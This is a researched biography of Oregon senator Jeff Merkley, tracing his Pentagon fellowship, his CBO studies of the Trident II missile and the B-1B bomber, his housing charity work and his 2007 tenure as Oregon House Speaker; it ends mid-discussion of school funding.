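# Jeff Merkley's Career: From Nuclear Weapons Analyst at the Congressional Budget Office to US Senator for Oregon

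## Education and first posts in Washington, 1979 to 1985

Jeff Merkley is a Democratic US senator for Oregon. He took his seat in January 2009 and won a fourth term in November 2026, in the same elections that gave his party back both the House and the Senate, according to OPB's *6 PNW lawmakers could gain powerful positions as Democrats flip Congress* (2026). Before he ran for anything he spent most of the 1980s in Washington as a defense analyst, first at the Pentagon and then at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that gives Congress cost estimates and policy analysis. After that he went home to Portland and ran housing charities. His main posts, in order:

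- 1979: bachelor's degree in international relations, Stanford University
- 1982: master's degree in public affairs, Princeton University
- 1982 to 1984 or 1985: fellow in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian staff that supports the secretary
- 1984 or 1985 to about 1989: nuclear weapons analyst, CBO
- 1991 to 1994: executive director, Portland Habitat for Humanity
- After 1994: director of housing development at Human Solutions, another Portland nonprofit, and for seven years president of the World Affairs Council of Oregon
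- 1999 to January 2009: member of the Oregon House of Representatives, and its Speaker from 2007
- Since January 2009: US senator, and since January 2025 the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee

Merkley holds a Master of Public Affairs (M.P.A.). The Daily Princetonian's *Jeffrey Merkley GS ’82* (2020) and Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Tiger of the Week* both list this degree, as does his entry in the Biographical Directory of the United States Congress, which appears in Voteview's *MERKLEY, Jeff (1956-)*. The Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Biography of Senator Jeff Merkley* lists a master's degree in "Public Policy", which loosely describes what he studied.

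### From Stanford to a fellowship

Merkley got into college on his strength in mathematics, according to his Senate office's *About Jeff*, and then studied a little of everything. A summer job in 1976 seems to have fixed his direction. At 19, he interned for Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator for Oregon. In *Jeff Merkley, the Unquiet American*, a 2017 profile that his office reposted, he recalled following debates on the Senate floor, briefing Hatfield on amendments and drafting letters to constituents about taxes. He waited tables and washed dishes to stay in the capital longer. The next year he came back to intern at a nonprofit that worked on the law of the sea negotiations.

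The fullest account of the years that followed is an interview he gave to an Oregon political site, in Ridenbaugh Press' *Merkley and the Beltway* (2008). He worked for a time at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in New York and was an editorial intern at the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. In 1980 he helped a Quaker organization build and run a camp in a Mexican village. In 1981 he was an intern with the Foreign Service, the US diplomatic corps, in New Delhi. (The article puts New Delhi between two stretches at Stanford, but he had graduated two years earlier, so it must belong to his time at Princeton.)

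Merkley applied to the Foreign Service and was accepted, but he turned it down. In New Delhi he had concluded that the service was becoming an agency that simply reported local conditions back to Washington. He also thought it discouraged its staff from getting too close to the country they lived in, whereas he liked to immerse himself in a place. He decided that he could do more by working on policy, and wanted to focus on poverty in developing countries and on limiting nuclear weapons and their spread. Nuclear weapons took up most of the rest of his decade.

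Merkley entered the federal government as a Presidential Management Intern, through a program for people fresh out of graduate school. His biographies call him a Presidential Management Fellow, but that title was not yet in use in 1982. *Executive Order 12008* (Carter, 1977) set up the program for "interns", and Ronald Reagan kept the word when he reissued the program's rules on May 24, 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982). Merkley finished at Princeton that year, and his selection may well have begun under Carter's order. This would have made little difference, because Reagan let people already in the process continue under the new terms.

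Selection began at universities, which held their own competitions and nominated graduate students who had, or would soon have, an advanced degree. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, screened the nominees. Those who passed then had to find a job, and OPM referred them to agencies for interviews, according to *Presidential Management Intern Program*, a notice from REE, the research arm of the Department of Agriculture. The head of the agency made the final decision on each placement. Reagan's order capped the intake at 200 a year, which fits Merkley's memory of a class of about 200.

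An appointment lasted up to two years, and the agency could add a third if OPM agreed. Interns had no right to a government job afterwards, but those who did well could receive permanent civil service status. The Vanguard, Portland State University's student newspaper, dates Merkley's appointment to 1982 in *Jeff Merkley*, and he told Ridenbaugh Press that he went to the CBO when the fellowship ended. The best estimate for that move is therefore 1984 if he served the normal term, or 1985 if the Pentagon extended it.

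The program continued for four decades after he left it. Reagan doubled the cap to 400 in 1988, and George W. Bush renamed the interns "fellows" in 2003, according to the Presidential Management Fellows Program's *Executive Orders (from present to past) pertaining to the Presidential Management Fellows* (2010). Barack Obama made it part of a wider set of programs for students and recent graduates in 2010. In February 2025, Donald Trump ordered OPM to "promptly terminate" the program in the White House's *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025). His stated aim was to shrink the government and reduce waste. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes government careers, replied in Government Executive's *‘Salting the earth’* (2025) that the order worked against that aim, because only about 7% of federal workers were under 30 and the program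 was one of the main ways to recruit young people.

OPM cancelled the announcement of the 2025 finalists, and in August it published the final rule ending the program, *Sunset of the Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025). It also cut the fellowship from two years to one. According to OPM's notice to agencies, fellows who had already served a year would lose their jobs unless they moved into another federal appointment by December 31, 2025.

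### At the Pentagon

Merkley wanted a position in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which he called the premier international position open to his class, and he was one of 12 finalists for it. Many of the applicants had strong military backgrounds, while Merkley had worked for Quakers and for Hatfield, whom Ridenbaugh Press describes as a pacifist. He remembered an interviewer asking, "Why would we hire someone like you for the Department of Defense?" He answered that national security involved much more than the military and that the Pentagon ought to include somebody with his kind of background. He got the job and a top secret clearance.

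His work there is thinly documented. The usual description is that he worked "on the security of American military technology", the wording in *Jeff Merkley for Senate (D-OR)* by the Council for Livable World, an arms control group. Only the 2008 interview gives any detail. In it, he says he wrote studies on nuclear deterrence and on "force survivability", meaning whether enough American weapons would survive a Soviet first strike to hit back. He says he also staffed a steering committee on technology transfer, the movement of militarily useful know-how to other countries.

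The Pentagon worried about technology transfer because the United States and its allies relied on better electronics, sensors and guidance systems instead of trying to match the Soviet Union tank for tank. Soviet agencies ran a large effort to buy, copy or steal this technology. Each success narrowed the American lead and saved the Soviet Union the cost of doing the research itself.

Nobody in the building disputed that, but they disagreed about what to do. Policy officials wanted tighter export controls, more classification and less access to information. Merkley called this "the Richard Perle side of the argument", after the assistant secretary of defense who led it. The Pentagon's research and development staff argued that controls would slow American science a lot and the leaks only a little. They believed the United States was ahead largely because its researchers could trade ideas freely,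 so restricting that exchange would reduce the lead the policy was supposed to protect.

The answer depends on how much the Soviets gained through open channels rather than espionage, and on how much of the American lead came from openness. Both are hard to measure, so two groups of informed people could understandably look at the same losses and want opposite things.

Merkley's task was to get the two sides to talk. He spent several months setting up the committee, and the argument went on long after he had finished. He mentioned no decision that came out of it. The sides were also unevenly matched. Perle had the full support of Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, which gave him more power than his third-level position would suggest, according to the Los Angeles Times' 1985 profile *Perle Wages Behind-the-Scenes Crusade Against Kremlin*. The profile describes him reminding a friendly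 Senate subcommittee, once again, that the Soviets were after American high-technology secrets. As a fellow in his twenties, Merkley was in no position to settle the dispute between Perle's office and the scientists, and he doesn't claim that he did.

Merkley described the two camps as "right-wing policy folks" and "non-right-wing scientists", and said he soon recognized that he was out of step with the Reagan administration. He liked the freedom of the post. He remembered that his pay came from outside the Pentagon, so he could ask touchy questions of people who were not his employers. That is a little hard to reconcile with Reagan's order, under which interns held positions in the agencies that took them on. Perhaps his placement had an unusual arrangement, or perhaps his memory of it had changed after 25 years.

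Merkley gave the interview in the spring of 2008, while he was running for the Senate against the Republican incumbent, Gordon Smith. The two had just clashed over a contract for tanker aircraft, and Smith had dug up a 1989 article by Merkley on the stealth bomber, so Merkley had good reason to play up his defense experience that week. But Ridenbaugh Press noticed that his campaign website barely mentioned the subject, which would be unexpected if he were inflating it. His account is specific, and he acknowledges an inconclusive result, so it is probably right in outline, though it rests on his word.

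Descriptions of Merkley's Pentagon job have changed over time. The Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *foreign policy and national security* describes him as a "national security analyst" at both the Pentagon and the CBO. More recently, in The Corvallis Advocate's *Sen. Merkley was a Pentagon Nuclear Weapons Analyst*, he called himself a nuclear weapons policy analyst at both. His studies of deterrence partly support that title, but the only Pentagon project he has described at any length was about exports and secrecy, and the title fits his years at the CBO much better.

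### The budget office and the nuclear buildup

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) offered him a permanent job as a nuclear arms analyst, which meant examining the Pentagon's weapons programs on behalf of Congress. Congress created the office in 1974, during a fight with Richard Nixon over spending, so that it would no longer have to rely on the White House for budget figures. The CBO's staff project federal spending and revenue, estimate what bills would cost, and write longer studies of particular programs.

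Those studies normally begin with a request from Congress, usually from the chair of a committee or subcommittee or from its ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party. The House and Senate Budget Committees have first call on the office's time. (As the ranking member of the Senate committee, Merkley can now ask for the kind of study he used to write.)

The studies make no recommendations. The office works for both parties in both chambers, and its numbers are useful only if both sides believe them. If it urged Congress to cancel a missile, the missile's supporters would have an excuse to ignore even its sound cost estimates. Alice Rivlin, the first director, ruled out recommendations from the start. A typical study instead sets out several options, often including the administration's own plan, and explains what each would cost and what it would buy. An analyst can still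 shape the debate by choosing which options to include and what to explain.

A nuclear analyst had plenty of weapons to cost. The long-range American nuclear force has three parts, together called the strategic triad: bombers, land-based missiles and submarine-based missiles. The argument for keeping all three is that they have different weaknesses. Bombers are slow, and an enemy may catch them on the ground or shoot them down, but a president can call them back. Missiles in silos are fast and accurate, but an enemy can target them because their locations are fixed. Submarines are very hard to find, but the missiles they carried throughout the 1980s were not accurate enough to destroy hardened targets, which are structures built to survive a nearby nuclear explosion, such as missile silos.

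By the end of the 1970s many American officials feared that Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to destroy most of the US silos in a single strike. This was the survivability problem that Merkley studied at the Pentagon. In October 1981 Reagan announced a plan to modernize all three parts of the triad at once:

- **Bombers:** 100 B-1B aircraft, a revival of a design that Jimmy Carter had cancelled in 1977, with a radar-evading "stealth" bomber, later named the B-2, to follow.
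- **Land-based missiles:** the MX, which carried ten warheads. Reagan wanted 100 of them but dropped Carter's scheme to shuttle them among thousands of shelters, and where to put them safely remained a sore point for years.
- **Submarine-based missiles:** the Trident II, also called the D5, a larger and more accurate weapon than the missiles it would replace, and the first submarine missile meant to threaten hardened targets.

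The plan also paid for better warning and communications systems, so that orders could get through during an attack.

By 1985 the B-1B was in production. Congress had limited MX deployment to 50 missiles because it was not convinced that they would be any safer in existing silos than the missiles already there. The Trident II was still in development, and the stealth bomber was so secret that most members of Congress could not learn its projected cost. All of these programs needed new money every year, and the main source of information about them was the Defense Department, which wanted to buy them. Merkley's two major CBO papers dealt with the B-1B and the Trident II.

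## Nuclear weapons studies at the Congressional Budget Office, 1985 to 1989

Merkley prepared at least four studies for the CBO. Three were about the Trident II missile and came out between February 1986 and November 1987, while Congress was deciding whether to start buying it and how the Navy should test it. He worked on these under Robert Hale and John Mayer, and colleagues helped with the cost estimates. The fourth study, from August 1988, was about the B-1B bomber.

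The Navy planned a fleet of about 20 Trident submarines with 24 missiles each. It had designed the first eight for the older Trident I missile and meant to refit each with the Trident II during an overhaul after about ten years. The later submarines would carry the Trident II from the start.

### How many missiles to use up in tests

Merkley's *Trident II Missile Test Program* (1986) examined the Navy's plans for testing the missile. The Senate Armed Services Committee and the defense subcommittee of Senate Appropriations had asked the CBO for the study. The Navy wanted to buy 844 Trident II missiles and fire 356 of them in tests, compared with 208 test missiles planned for the Trident I and 123 for the Air Force's MX. At an average of about $40 million per missile, the test program would cost about $14 billion.

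The Navy had divided the tests into three groups:

- 40 flights in the first three years, to measure the missile's reliability and accuracy for use in the US nuclear war plan
- 260 flights over the next 20 years, to keep those figures up to date and catch new faults
- 56 flights from submarines that had just left the shipyard, to show that they could launch

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, had required the initial 40 tests to give 90% confidence that the missile's true reliability was no more than 10 percentage points below its reliability in the tests. If 36 of the 40 missiles worked, for example, the test reliability would be 90%. A missile with a true reliability of 80% would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the Navy could be about 92% confident that the true figure was above 80%, and the missile would pass.

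Nobody could know in advance how many missiles would fail, so Merkley calculated the chance that a missile with a true success rate of 90% would pass. That chance was 90% with 40 flights and 71% with 36.

That is a steep drop for four fewer missiles. Merkley printed only the results, but binomial arithmetic reproduces them. The missile can fail six times in 40 flights and still meet the standard, but only four times in 36, because a fifth failure would leave the Navy about 89% confident, just short of the required 90%. A missile that fails one time in ten will average 4 failures in 40 flights and 3.6 in 36, so the shorter series permits two fewer failures while the expected number hardly changes.

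So the fall from 90% to 71% mostly reflects the position of the cutoff, and it exaggerates how much information the Navy would miss. Merkley also calculated that the average error in the reliability estimate would rise only from 3.7 to 4.0 percentage points. The Navy could also adjust the series as results came in. It had stopped the equivalent Trident I tests after 31 of 40 flights because they were going well, and it could extend the Trident II series by using missiles intended for the later tests.

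Most of the possible savings were in those later tests. The Joint Chiefs' guidance required six flights a year, while the Navy planned 16 a year at first and then 12. The Navy argued that it needed the extra flights to measure accuracy, but Merkley found that cutting to six would add no more than six feet to the average error, changing a warhead's chance of destroying a very hard target by less than one percentage point. The Navy also pointed to the many conditions a missile might meet at sea. Merkley replied that the Navy would already have flown the missile as many as 70 times by then and could use mathematical models to fill gaps.

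Finding faults quickly was a better reason for more flights. If a defect affected one missile in ten and only flight tests could reveal it, the Navy would need ten flights on average to see it. That would take 10 months at 12 flights a year and 20 months at six. But the Navy also inspected and tested missiles on the ground. If it found three out of four problems that way, the wait would be about three months at 12 flights a year and five months at six.

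Merkley compared the Navy's plan with two smaller programs:

| Program | Test missiles | Savings over the program | Chance of meeting the initial standard | Average time to find a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy's plan | 356 | none | 90% | 3 to 10 months |
| Moderate | 251 | $4.1 billion | 71% | 4 to 15 months |
| Minimum | 181 | $6.7 billion | 71% | 5 to 20 months |

He wrote that both smaller programs would comply with the Joint Chiefs' guidance. That is a little generous, since by his own figures the initial series had a 29% chance of falling short, in which case the Navy would have needed more flights. He also warned Congress that buying fewer missiles would not be enough. Without a clear ceiling, the Navy might keep testing at its planned rate until 1994 and then have almost nothing left to test for four years.

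### What the missile could destroy, and at what cost

The House Budget Committee asked more broadly what the Trident II would add and whether there were cheaper ways to proceed. The missiles would cost $26 billion by 2000. Including the submarines and their operation through 2030, the total would be about $105 billion.

Merkley's *Trident II Missiles* (1986) measures capability mainly by single shot kill probability, the chance that a warhead destroys its target if it arrives and explodes. This probability depends on the warhead's explosive power, the missile's accuracy and the target's hardness, which analysts rate in pounds per square inch (psi) of blast pressure. A 5,000-psi silo has a 50% chance of major structural damage at that pressure.

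Blast pressure falls quickly with distance, so accuracy matters a great deal. The Trident I carried a 100-kiloton warhead, equivalent to 100,000 tons of TNT, and half its shots would land within about 900 feet of the target. Its kill probability against a 5,000-psi silo was 13%. The same warhead on the Trident II, with half its shots landing within 500 feet, would have a kill probability of 37%. A new 475-kiloton warhead would raise that to 79%.

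Missiles also break down, and Merkley assumed that 80% of them would deliver a working warhead. The chance of destroying a target is then:

1 − (1 − kill probability × reliability)^N

where N is the number of warheads aimed at it. For one of the large Trident II warheads, 0.79 × 0.8 gives a 63% chance of success and a 37% chance of failure. Two such warheads would both fail about 14% of the time (0.368 squared), so together they have about an 86% chance of destroying the silo. Two Trident I warheads, at 0.13 each, have about a 20% chance. The formula treats the two attempts as independent, which makes sense if the warheads come from different missiles. Two on the same missile would both be lost if it broke down.

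Merkley applied this method to a hypothetical set of 2,000 targets, roughly the number of hardened strategic sites in the Soviet Union. He assumed a hardness of 2,000 psi and at most two warheads per target. In 1986 American submarine missiles could destroy 28% of them. Under the administration's plan, that would rise to 85% by 2000, or 90% if the land-based missiles also survived to be used. He also tried a set of 500 targets, for a more limited attack.

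The table compares the plan with his three alternatives. "Hard-target warheads" are land-based and submarine missile warheads that have a good chance of destroying a target that is at least moderately hardened.

| Course of action | Trident II submarines in 2000 | Hard-target warheads | Share of 2,000 targets destroyed from submarines | Share of 500 targets destroyed from submarines | Total savings (1987 dollars) |
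|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration's plan | 20 | 6,800 | 85% | 93% | none |
| Cancel the refit of the first eight submarines | 12 | 4,880 | 75% | 93% | $5.3 billion |
| Cancel the refit, put Trident I on four more submarines and delay buying Trident II | 8 | 3,920 | 63% | 89% | $2.9 billion |
| Cancel Trident II | 0 | 2,000 | 32% | 33% | $9.6 billion |

Canceling the refit appears to offer the best tradeoff. It would remove 40% of the hard-target warheads planned for submarines but reduce effectiveness by only 10 percentage points against the large target set, and not at all against the small one. The full plan would have put 4,800 such warheads at sea, more than could be used against 2,000 targets in Merkley's model.

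The delay would save less in the long run than canceling the refit, even though the Navy would buy fewer missiles, because the Navy would have to spend about $3.5 billion to keep the Trident II design and manufacturing team together for three years and alter four submarines already under construction. But the delay would save $1.4 billion in the first five years, compared with $0.5 billion for canceling the refit, which might appeal to a Congress trying to cut the next few budgets. Canceling the missile would mean reopening the closed Trident I production line, at a cost of $3.5 billion to $5.2 billion, and buying 395 more of the old missiles. The $9.6 billion savings estimate is based on the higher of those costs.

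The percentages are uncertain because the results of different methods for calculating kill probability could vary by 10% to 15%, and because nobody outside the Soviet Union knew exactly how much blast its silos could withstand. Merkley told readers to use the figures only to compare plans.

### The argument over hardened targets

Whether the United States should want this capability at all was a harder question, and Merkley set out the arguments without choosing a side.

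Supporters of the Trident II worried about a limited Soviet attack, such as one on American missile silos. American submarines would survive, but their existing missiles could not reliably destroy Soviet silos or command bunkers. Bombers could, but they would take hours to arrive. The president might have to choose between doing little and attacking Soviet cities, and Soviet leaders might bet that he would not attack cities because they could attack American cities in return. Supporters argued that the Trident II would let him respond with a similar limited attack, which would give Soviet leaders less reason to attack.

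Supporters also believed that Soviet leaders valued their own political control and military power above all, so a threat to bunkers and silos would deter even an all-out attack better than a threat to factories. And the Soviet Union already had about three and a half times as many hard-target missile warheads as the United States.

Opponents thought the limited attack was implausible. A strike on all 1,000 American silos would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people immediately and millions more through fallout, and it would leave the United States with about 5,000 warheads on submarines. Soviet leaders could hardly count on American restraint after that. A president who wanted a limited response would have plenty of unhardened targets away from cities, such as airfields, oil fields and military bases.

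They also feared that the missile would make a crisis more dangerous. Submarines can fire from close range, with little warning, and a force that can destroy silos in retaliation can also destroy them in a first strike. Soviet commanders might therefore prepare to launch their missiles as soon as they detected an attack, leaving less time to discover a false alarm.

Supporters answered that the Soviet Union could move its missiles onto vehicles or submarines, where they would be hard to hit, and would then have no need to fire early. Opponents replied that silos already protected Soviet missiles well enough as long as the United States didn't build weapons to destroy them. Mobile missiles would also be harder to count under a treaty.

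The Navy could have offset the Trident II's improved accuracy with smaller warheads, although some supporters considered greater hard-target capability an unavoidable result of better technology. Merkley calculated that a 25-kiloton warhead on the Trident II would be about as effective against hardened targets as the 100-kiloton warhead on the Trident I, with less damage to the surroundings.

The main disagreement was about what Soviet leaders would believe and do, which kill probabilities could not settle. The numbers do help in deciding how many missiles to buy. Twelve Trident II submarines would do as well as 20 against 500 targets, and eight would do nearly as well. Anyone who wanted only the option of a limited response had little reason to pay for the refit. It would mainly help the United States attack all the hardened Soviet sites at once, the capability opponents found most threatening.

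### Twelve warheads or eight

Merkley prepared the Congressional Budget Office's *The Trident II Missile Test Program* (1987) after the ranking member of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked whether testing the missile with twelve warheads would interfere with an arms treaty. By late 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would limit long-range nuclear warheads. The Navy was developing two versions of the Trident II, one with eight large warheads and another with twelve small ones. It had flown the twelve-warhead version once, using ten of the twelve positions, and planned to fly it with all twelve within weeks.

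Neither country could see how many warheads were inside the other's missiles. Negotiators could get around this by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile, regardless of how many warheads a particular missile carried, but then they had to agree on the number. Merkley examined three ways to handle this.

The United States could finish the tests and still insist that each missile count as carrying eight warheads. This would suit the Navy, but the Soviet Union would object that the United States could leave the treaty and quickly add four warheads to every missile. The Soviets might demand concessions elsewhere in return.

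Alternatively, the United States could finish the tests and accept a count of twelve warheads per missile. Each missile with eight large warheads would then use up four extra places under the treaty limit, which Merkley called "phantom" warheads. He designed two possible forces to fit the American proposal of 4,800 warheads on ballistic missiles. The force with 108 eight-warhead missiles had 432 phantom warheads, and the force with 234 had 936.

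He then compared each force with one in which real warheads replaced the phantoms. Even against 5,000 targets, the phantoms reduced the share of targets destroyed by no more than 12 percentage points, or 10 points after a Soviet attack. He doubted that this would weaken deterrence much, but he thought the political problem would be harder because the treaty would set equal limits but leave the United States with fewer missile warheads than the Soviet Union.

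A count of twelve would also shrink the submarine fleet. If the United States put 3,500 of its permitted warheads at sea, it could have 18 Trident submarines with a count of eight but only 12 with a count of twelve. The Soviet Union would then gain more from finding and sinking each one.

The remaining choice was to cancel further tests of the twelve-warhead version and ask that the missile be counted as carrying eight. The Soviet Union might argue that one or two flights, plus computer models, had already proved the design, but those flights had used early development missiles, years before the Navy planned to deploy that version. There was also a precedent in the SALT II treaty, in which the Soviet Union had accepted that the land-based Minuteman III carried three warheads even though the United States had tested it with seven.

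An obvious compromise was to keep flying the twelve-warhead version but never with more than eight warheads aboard. Merkley saw that the Navy could still test all twelve positions by using different ones on different flights.

Merkley made no recommendation in the study, but he came closer to favoring one side than he had in his earlier Trident papers. He described the drawbacks of canceling the tests as modest, with a delay of a few months at most and none to the twelve-warhead version if the Navy resumed work on it by 1990. He also advised Congress to act as soon as possible if it meant to limit the tests.

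### What became of the Trident II plans

START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, counted eight warheads on each Trident II missile. The Americans wanted this number, and it avoided counting warheads that did not exist. Other counting rules produced undercounts. A bomber designed to fly into enemy airspace counted as a single warhead, however many it carried. Partly for this reason, the Congressional Budget Office's *Budgetary and Military Effects of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) Treaty* (1990) estimated that a treaty often described as halving the American arsenal would cut it by about a quarter.

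The Navy bought the Trident II but scaled back its plans as the Cold War ended. By 1993 it expected to have 18 submarines instead of 20, and to buy 628 missiles instead of 844, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Rethinking the Trident Force* (1993). It had also proposed halving flight tests to six a year, the rate in Merkley's minimum program. It still hoped to refit the first eight submarines between 2001 and 2010, but eventually refitted four and converted the other four to carry conventional cruise missiles.

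Some of these outcomes resemble options that Merkley had analyzed, but there is no evidence that his studies caused them. The collapse of the Soviet Union and falling defense budgets would explain the cuts on their own.

### The B-1B study and his departure

Merkley's *The B-1B bomber and options for enhancements* (1988) is 94 pages long. Only its library catalogue entries could be found. They name him as its author but do not give his conclusions or the options he compared.

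GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reported that tests of the B-1B bomber in the spring of 1988 had exposed a major problem in its defensive electronics, which would prevent it from performing as expected. It was also unclear at the time whether the B-1B would work well as a cruise missile carrier, and what changes it might need.

The August 1988 study is the last dated evidence of Merkley's work at the CBO. According to one profile, he left in 1989, which is plausible. Bonita Dombey, a colleague who had helped him with the 1986 study of the missile's costs and capability, wrote the office's February 1990 analysis of START. Merkley knew the subject well, but his name does not appear in the acknowledgments. He returned to Portland in 1991.

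## Housing work in Portland and the Oregon House, 1991 to 2009

Merkley wanted to move home but struggled to work out what he would do there. "There wasn't a big market for nuclear policy analysts in Oregon," he told his Senate office. He began volunteering for Habitat for Humanity, and its Portland branch soon hired him as executive director, a job he held from 1991 to 1994.

### Habitat and Human Solutions

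Habitat is an ecumenical Christian housing charity that started in Americus, Georgia, in 1976, according to Idealist's *Habitat for Humanity of Oregon*. Low-income families help volunteers build the houses, according to Wong's Portland Tribune report *Merkley* (2023). The families then buy the houses from Habitat. Volunteer labor keeps the price down, and Habitat traditionally sold at no profit and charged no interest on the mortgage. It puts the repayments toward more houses, but the money comes in slowly, so a local branch always needs new donors and volunteers.

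Merkley started the Walk for Humanity and began developing a home-building center. There seem to be no published figures for how many homes the branch built under him or how much money it raised.

He also started a pilot project for YouthBuild, in which young people affected by gangs built homes in their own neighborhoods. YouthBuild programs combine schooling with construction work. At one in Central Oregon that Merkley visited as a senator, students spent two days a week working toward a high school diploma and two days building affordable homes, and earned construction certificates. The program's students had built or repaired 25 homes in about ten years, according to The Nugget Newspaper's *Senator Merkley visits Heart of Oregon YouthBuild* (2019). At that rate, the main benefit is probably the training rather than the housing.

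After Habitat, Merkley became director of housing development at Human Solutions, where he worked on affordable housing complexes and launched Oregon's first individual development account program. These savings accounts are for people with low incomes. The program adds a multiple of what they save if they spend the total on an approved purpose, such as buying a home, going to college or starting a business.

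Neighborhood Partnerships' *Individual Development Accounts (IDAs)* reports that Oregon savers now receive five dollars for every dollar they save in an IDA, so someone who saves $1,000 has $6,000 to spend. A state tax credit pays for the match.

Merkley kept up his interest in foreign policy as president of the World Affairs Council of Oregon, a nonprofit that runs public talks and classes on international affairs. He held the post for seven years and then stayed on as a trustee.

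### From new member to Speaker

Merkley won a seat in the Oregon House in 1998, representing part of east Portland. He succeeded Frank Shields, who had reached his term limit and moved to the state Senate. Merkley expected to leave when he reached his own limit, but Oregon's term limits were struck down and he stayed for ten years. House Democrats chose him as their leader after the 2003 session.

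House Democrats were in the minority, which left Merkley with little power. The Speaker presides over the House, appoints committees and their chairs, and decides which committee handles each bill. A Speaker can therefore stop a bill from reaching a vote even if most members support it.

In 2005, House Democrats tried nearly a dozen times to force debate on bills that Republicans had blocked, but failed every time. In August the Republican Speaker, Karen Minnis, had the rules changed to stop these attempts. Merkley protested on the floor until she threatened to turn off his microphone, or did turn it off, according to *Jeff Merkley Goes Down Fighting* (2005), an activist's account in BlueOregon.

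Minnis said the Democrats had brought the change on themselves by using the tactic to score points with voters. Mitch Greenlick, a Portland Democrat, replied that the House leadership could now stop any bill or vote. One reader of BlueOregon, a site popular with Democrats, thought Merkley had overreached. The reader wrote that leaders of both parties had always blocked bills they disliked, and that the Democrats had gained nothing and ended up with tighter rules.

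Before the 2006 election, Merkley promised in *House Dems* (2006) that his party would tell voters exactly what it would do with a majority, and listed a dozen policies. The Democrats won 31 of the 60 seats and unanimously nominated him for Speaker. He later called the majority "a big surprise", because incumbents rarely lose.

The new leaders said they would not retaliate for 2005, according to a newspaper report quoted in BlueOregon's *House Dems promise "the most open, accessible session in at least a generation"* (2006). Merkley asked Mark Hatfield, the Republican he had interned for at 19, to swear him in. He had committee chairs sit beside vice chairs from the other party, and he restored the independence of the House parliamentarian, who advises on the rules. He also told a neighborhood meeting that he backed a $10 limit on gifts to legislators, according to Ashton's *Oregon's new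 House Speaker tells outer SE Portland neighbors about legislature's shake-up* (2007).

He had practical reasons to be friendly. A bill needs 31 votes to pass the Oregon House, so a single Democrat could defeat any bill that every Republican opposed. This happened in June 2007, when a bill to explore public funding for stem cell research failed by 29 votes to 30. Betty Komp, a Catholic Democrat from a religious district, cast one of the decisive votes against it.

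### The 2007 session

The session ran for 172 days, from January 8 to June 28. Democrats also controlled the state Senate, under its president, Peter Courtney, and Governor Ted Kulongoski was a Democrat. The party had not held both chambers and the governorship for 16 years.

The table shows the votes on some of the main laws. Its sources are Vote Smart, which tracks voting records, and two statements by the Human Rights Campaign, a gay rights group.

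| Law | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy day fund | 48–9 | 21–8 |
| Nutrition standards for food sold in schools | 46–11 | 22–5 |
| 25% renewable electricity by 2025 for the largest utilities | 41–18 | 20–10 |
| Wider smoking ban | 38–21 | 18–12 |
| 36% interest cap on consumer loans | 37–21 | 18–11 |
| Ban on discrimination by sexual orientation and gender identity | 35–25 | 21–7 (before House amendments) |
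| Domestic partnerships for same-sex couples | 34–26 | 21–9 |

With only 31 Democrats in the House, every one of these laws had at least three Republican votes there.

### The rainy day fund

Oregon relies heavily on income tax, which falls sharply in a recession, and it had no general savings to make up the loss. A rule known as the kicker also made saving difficult. If corporate tax revenue exceeded the official forecast by at least 2%, the state had to return the entire surplus to corporations as a tax credit. In March 2007 the expected credit was $315 million, the largest ever, according to Warner's *Staff Measure Summary* (2007).

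Voters had put the kicker in the state constitution in 2000, so legislators could not simply keep the money. The constitution did let two-thirds of each chamber raise the forecast afterwards, which would shrink or eliminate the surplus, but that took 40 votes in the House, nine more than the Democrats had.

An early version of the bill failed. Republicans objected that it would take the refund from nearly 12,000 small businesses and other corporations with low incomes. They also proposed requiring a two-thirds vote to spend the savings. On February 28, Democratic leaders from both chambers and House Republican leaders announced a deal. In *Oregon's Legislative Rainy Day Fund—Corporate Kicker Agreement*, Republican representative Dennis Richardson (2007) wrote that nearly 90% of small corporations would still get their refunds. Large corporations would give up theirs once, and major business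 groups accepted this as long as the money went into savings.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2707* (2007) set these terms:

- **Deposits:** most of the corporate surplus at the start, then up to 1% of general spending from whatever was left at the end of each two-year budget.
- **Limit:** deposits stop once the fund reaches 7.5% of general revenue.
- **Withdrawals:** three-fifths of each chamber must agree, and there must be evidence of a downturn, such as two straight quarters of falling employment. Legislators can spend no more than two-thirds of the balance in one budget period.

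"It shouldn't have been that hard to create a savings account," Merkley said at the neighborhood meeting, two days before the Senate passed the bill.

The fund received $319 million from the kicker, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor's Priorities 2008* (2008), which also claimed credit for Kulongoski. The office expected this fund and an older education reserve to hold a combined $800 million by mid-2009. That was about 5% of the state's $15.1 billion budget, while economists generally recommended 10% to 12%. The Oregon Center for Public Policy's *It Better Only Drizzle* (2007) called the new fund inadequate protection against the next downturn. Richardson also thought the fund could have been larger.

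The other half of the deal failed, and the minimum tax on corporations stayed at $10 a year, where it had been since 1931. The leaders had agreed to replace it with a scale that rose to $50,000 for the largest companies. Russ Walker, the Oregon director of the anti-tax group FreedomWorks, worked behind the scenes to defeat this change, according to *They won some, they lost some in 2007 legislative session* (2007), an article on the group's own website.

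### Schools, universities and taxes

The legislature gave public schools $6.245 billion for 2007 to 2009, an 18% increase, according to the Speaker's press release in Oregon Catalyst's *House Speaker Reviews Session* (2007) and Education Week's *Education Funding* (2007). Richardson put the increase at 17%. Some later summaries of Merkley's record say 14%, or $1 billion. The dollar amount is about right, but $1 billion was 18% or 19% of the previous budget.

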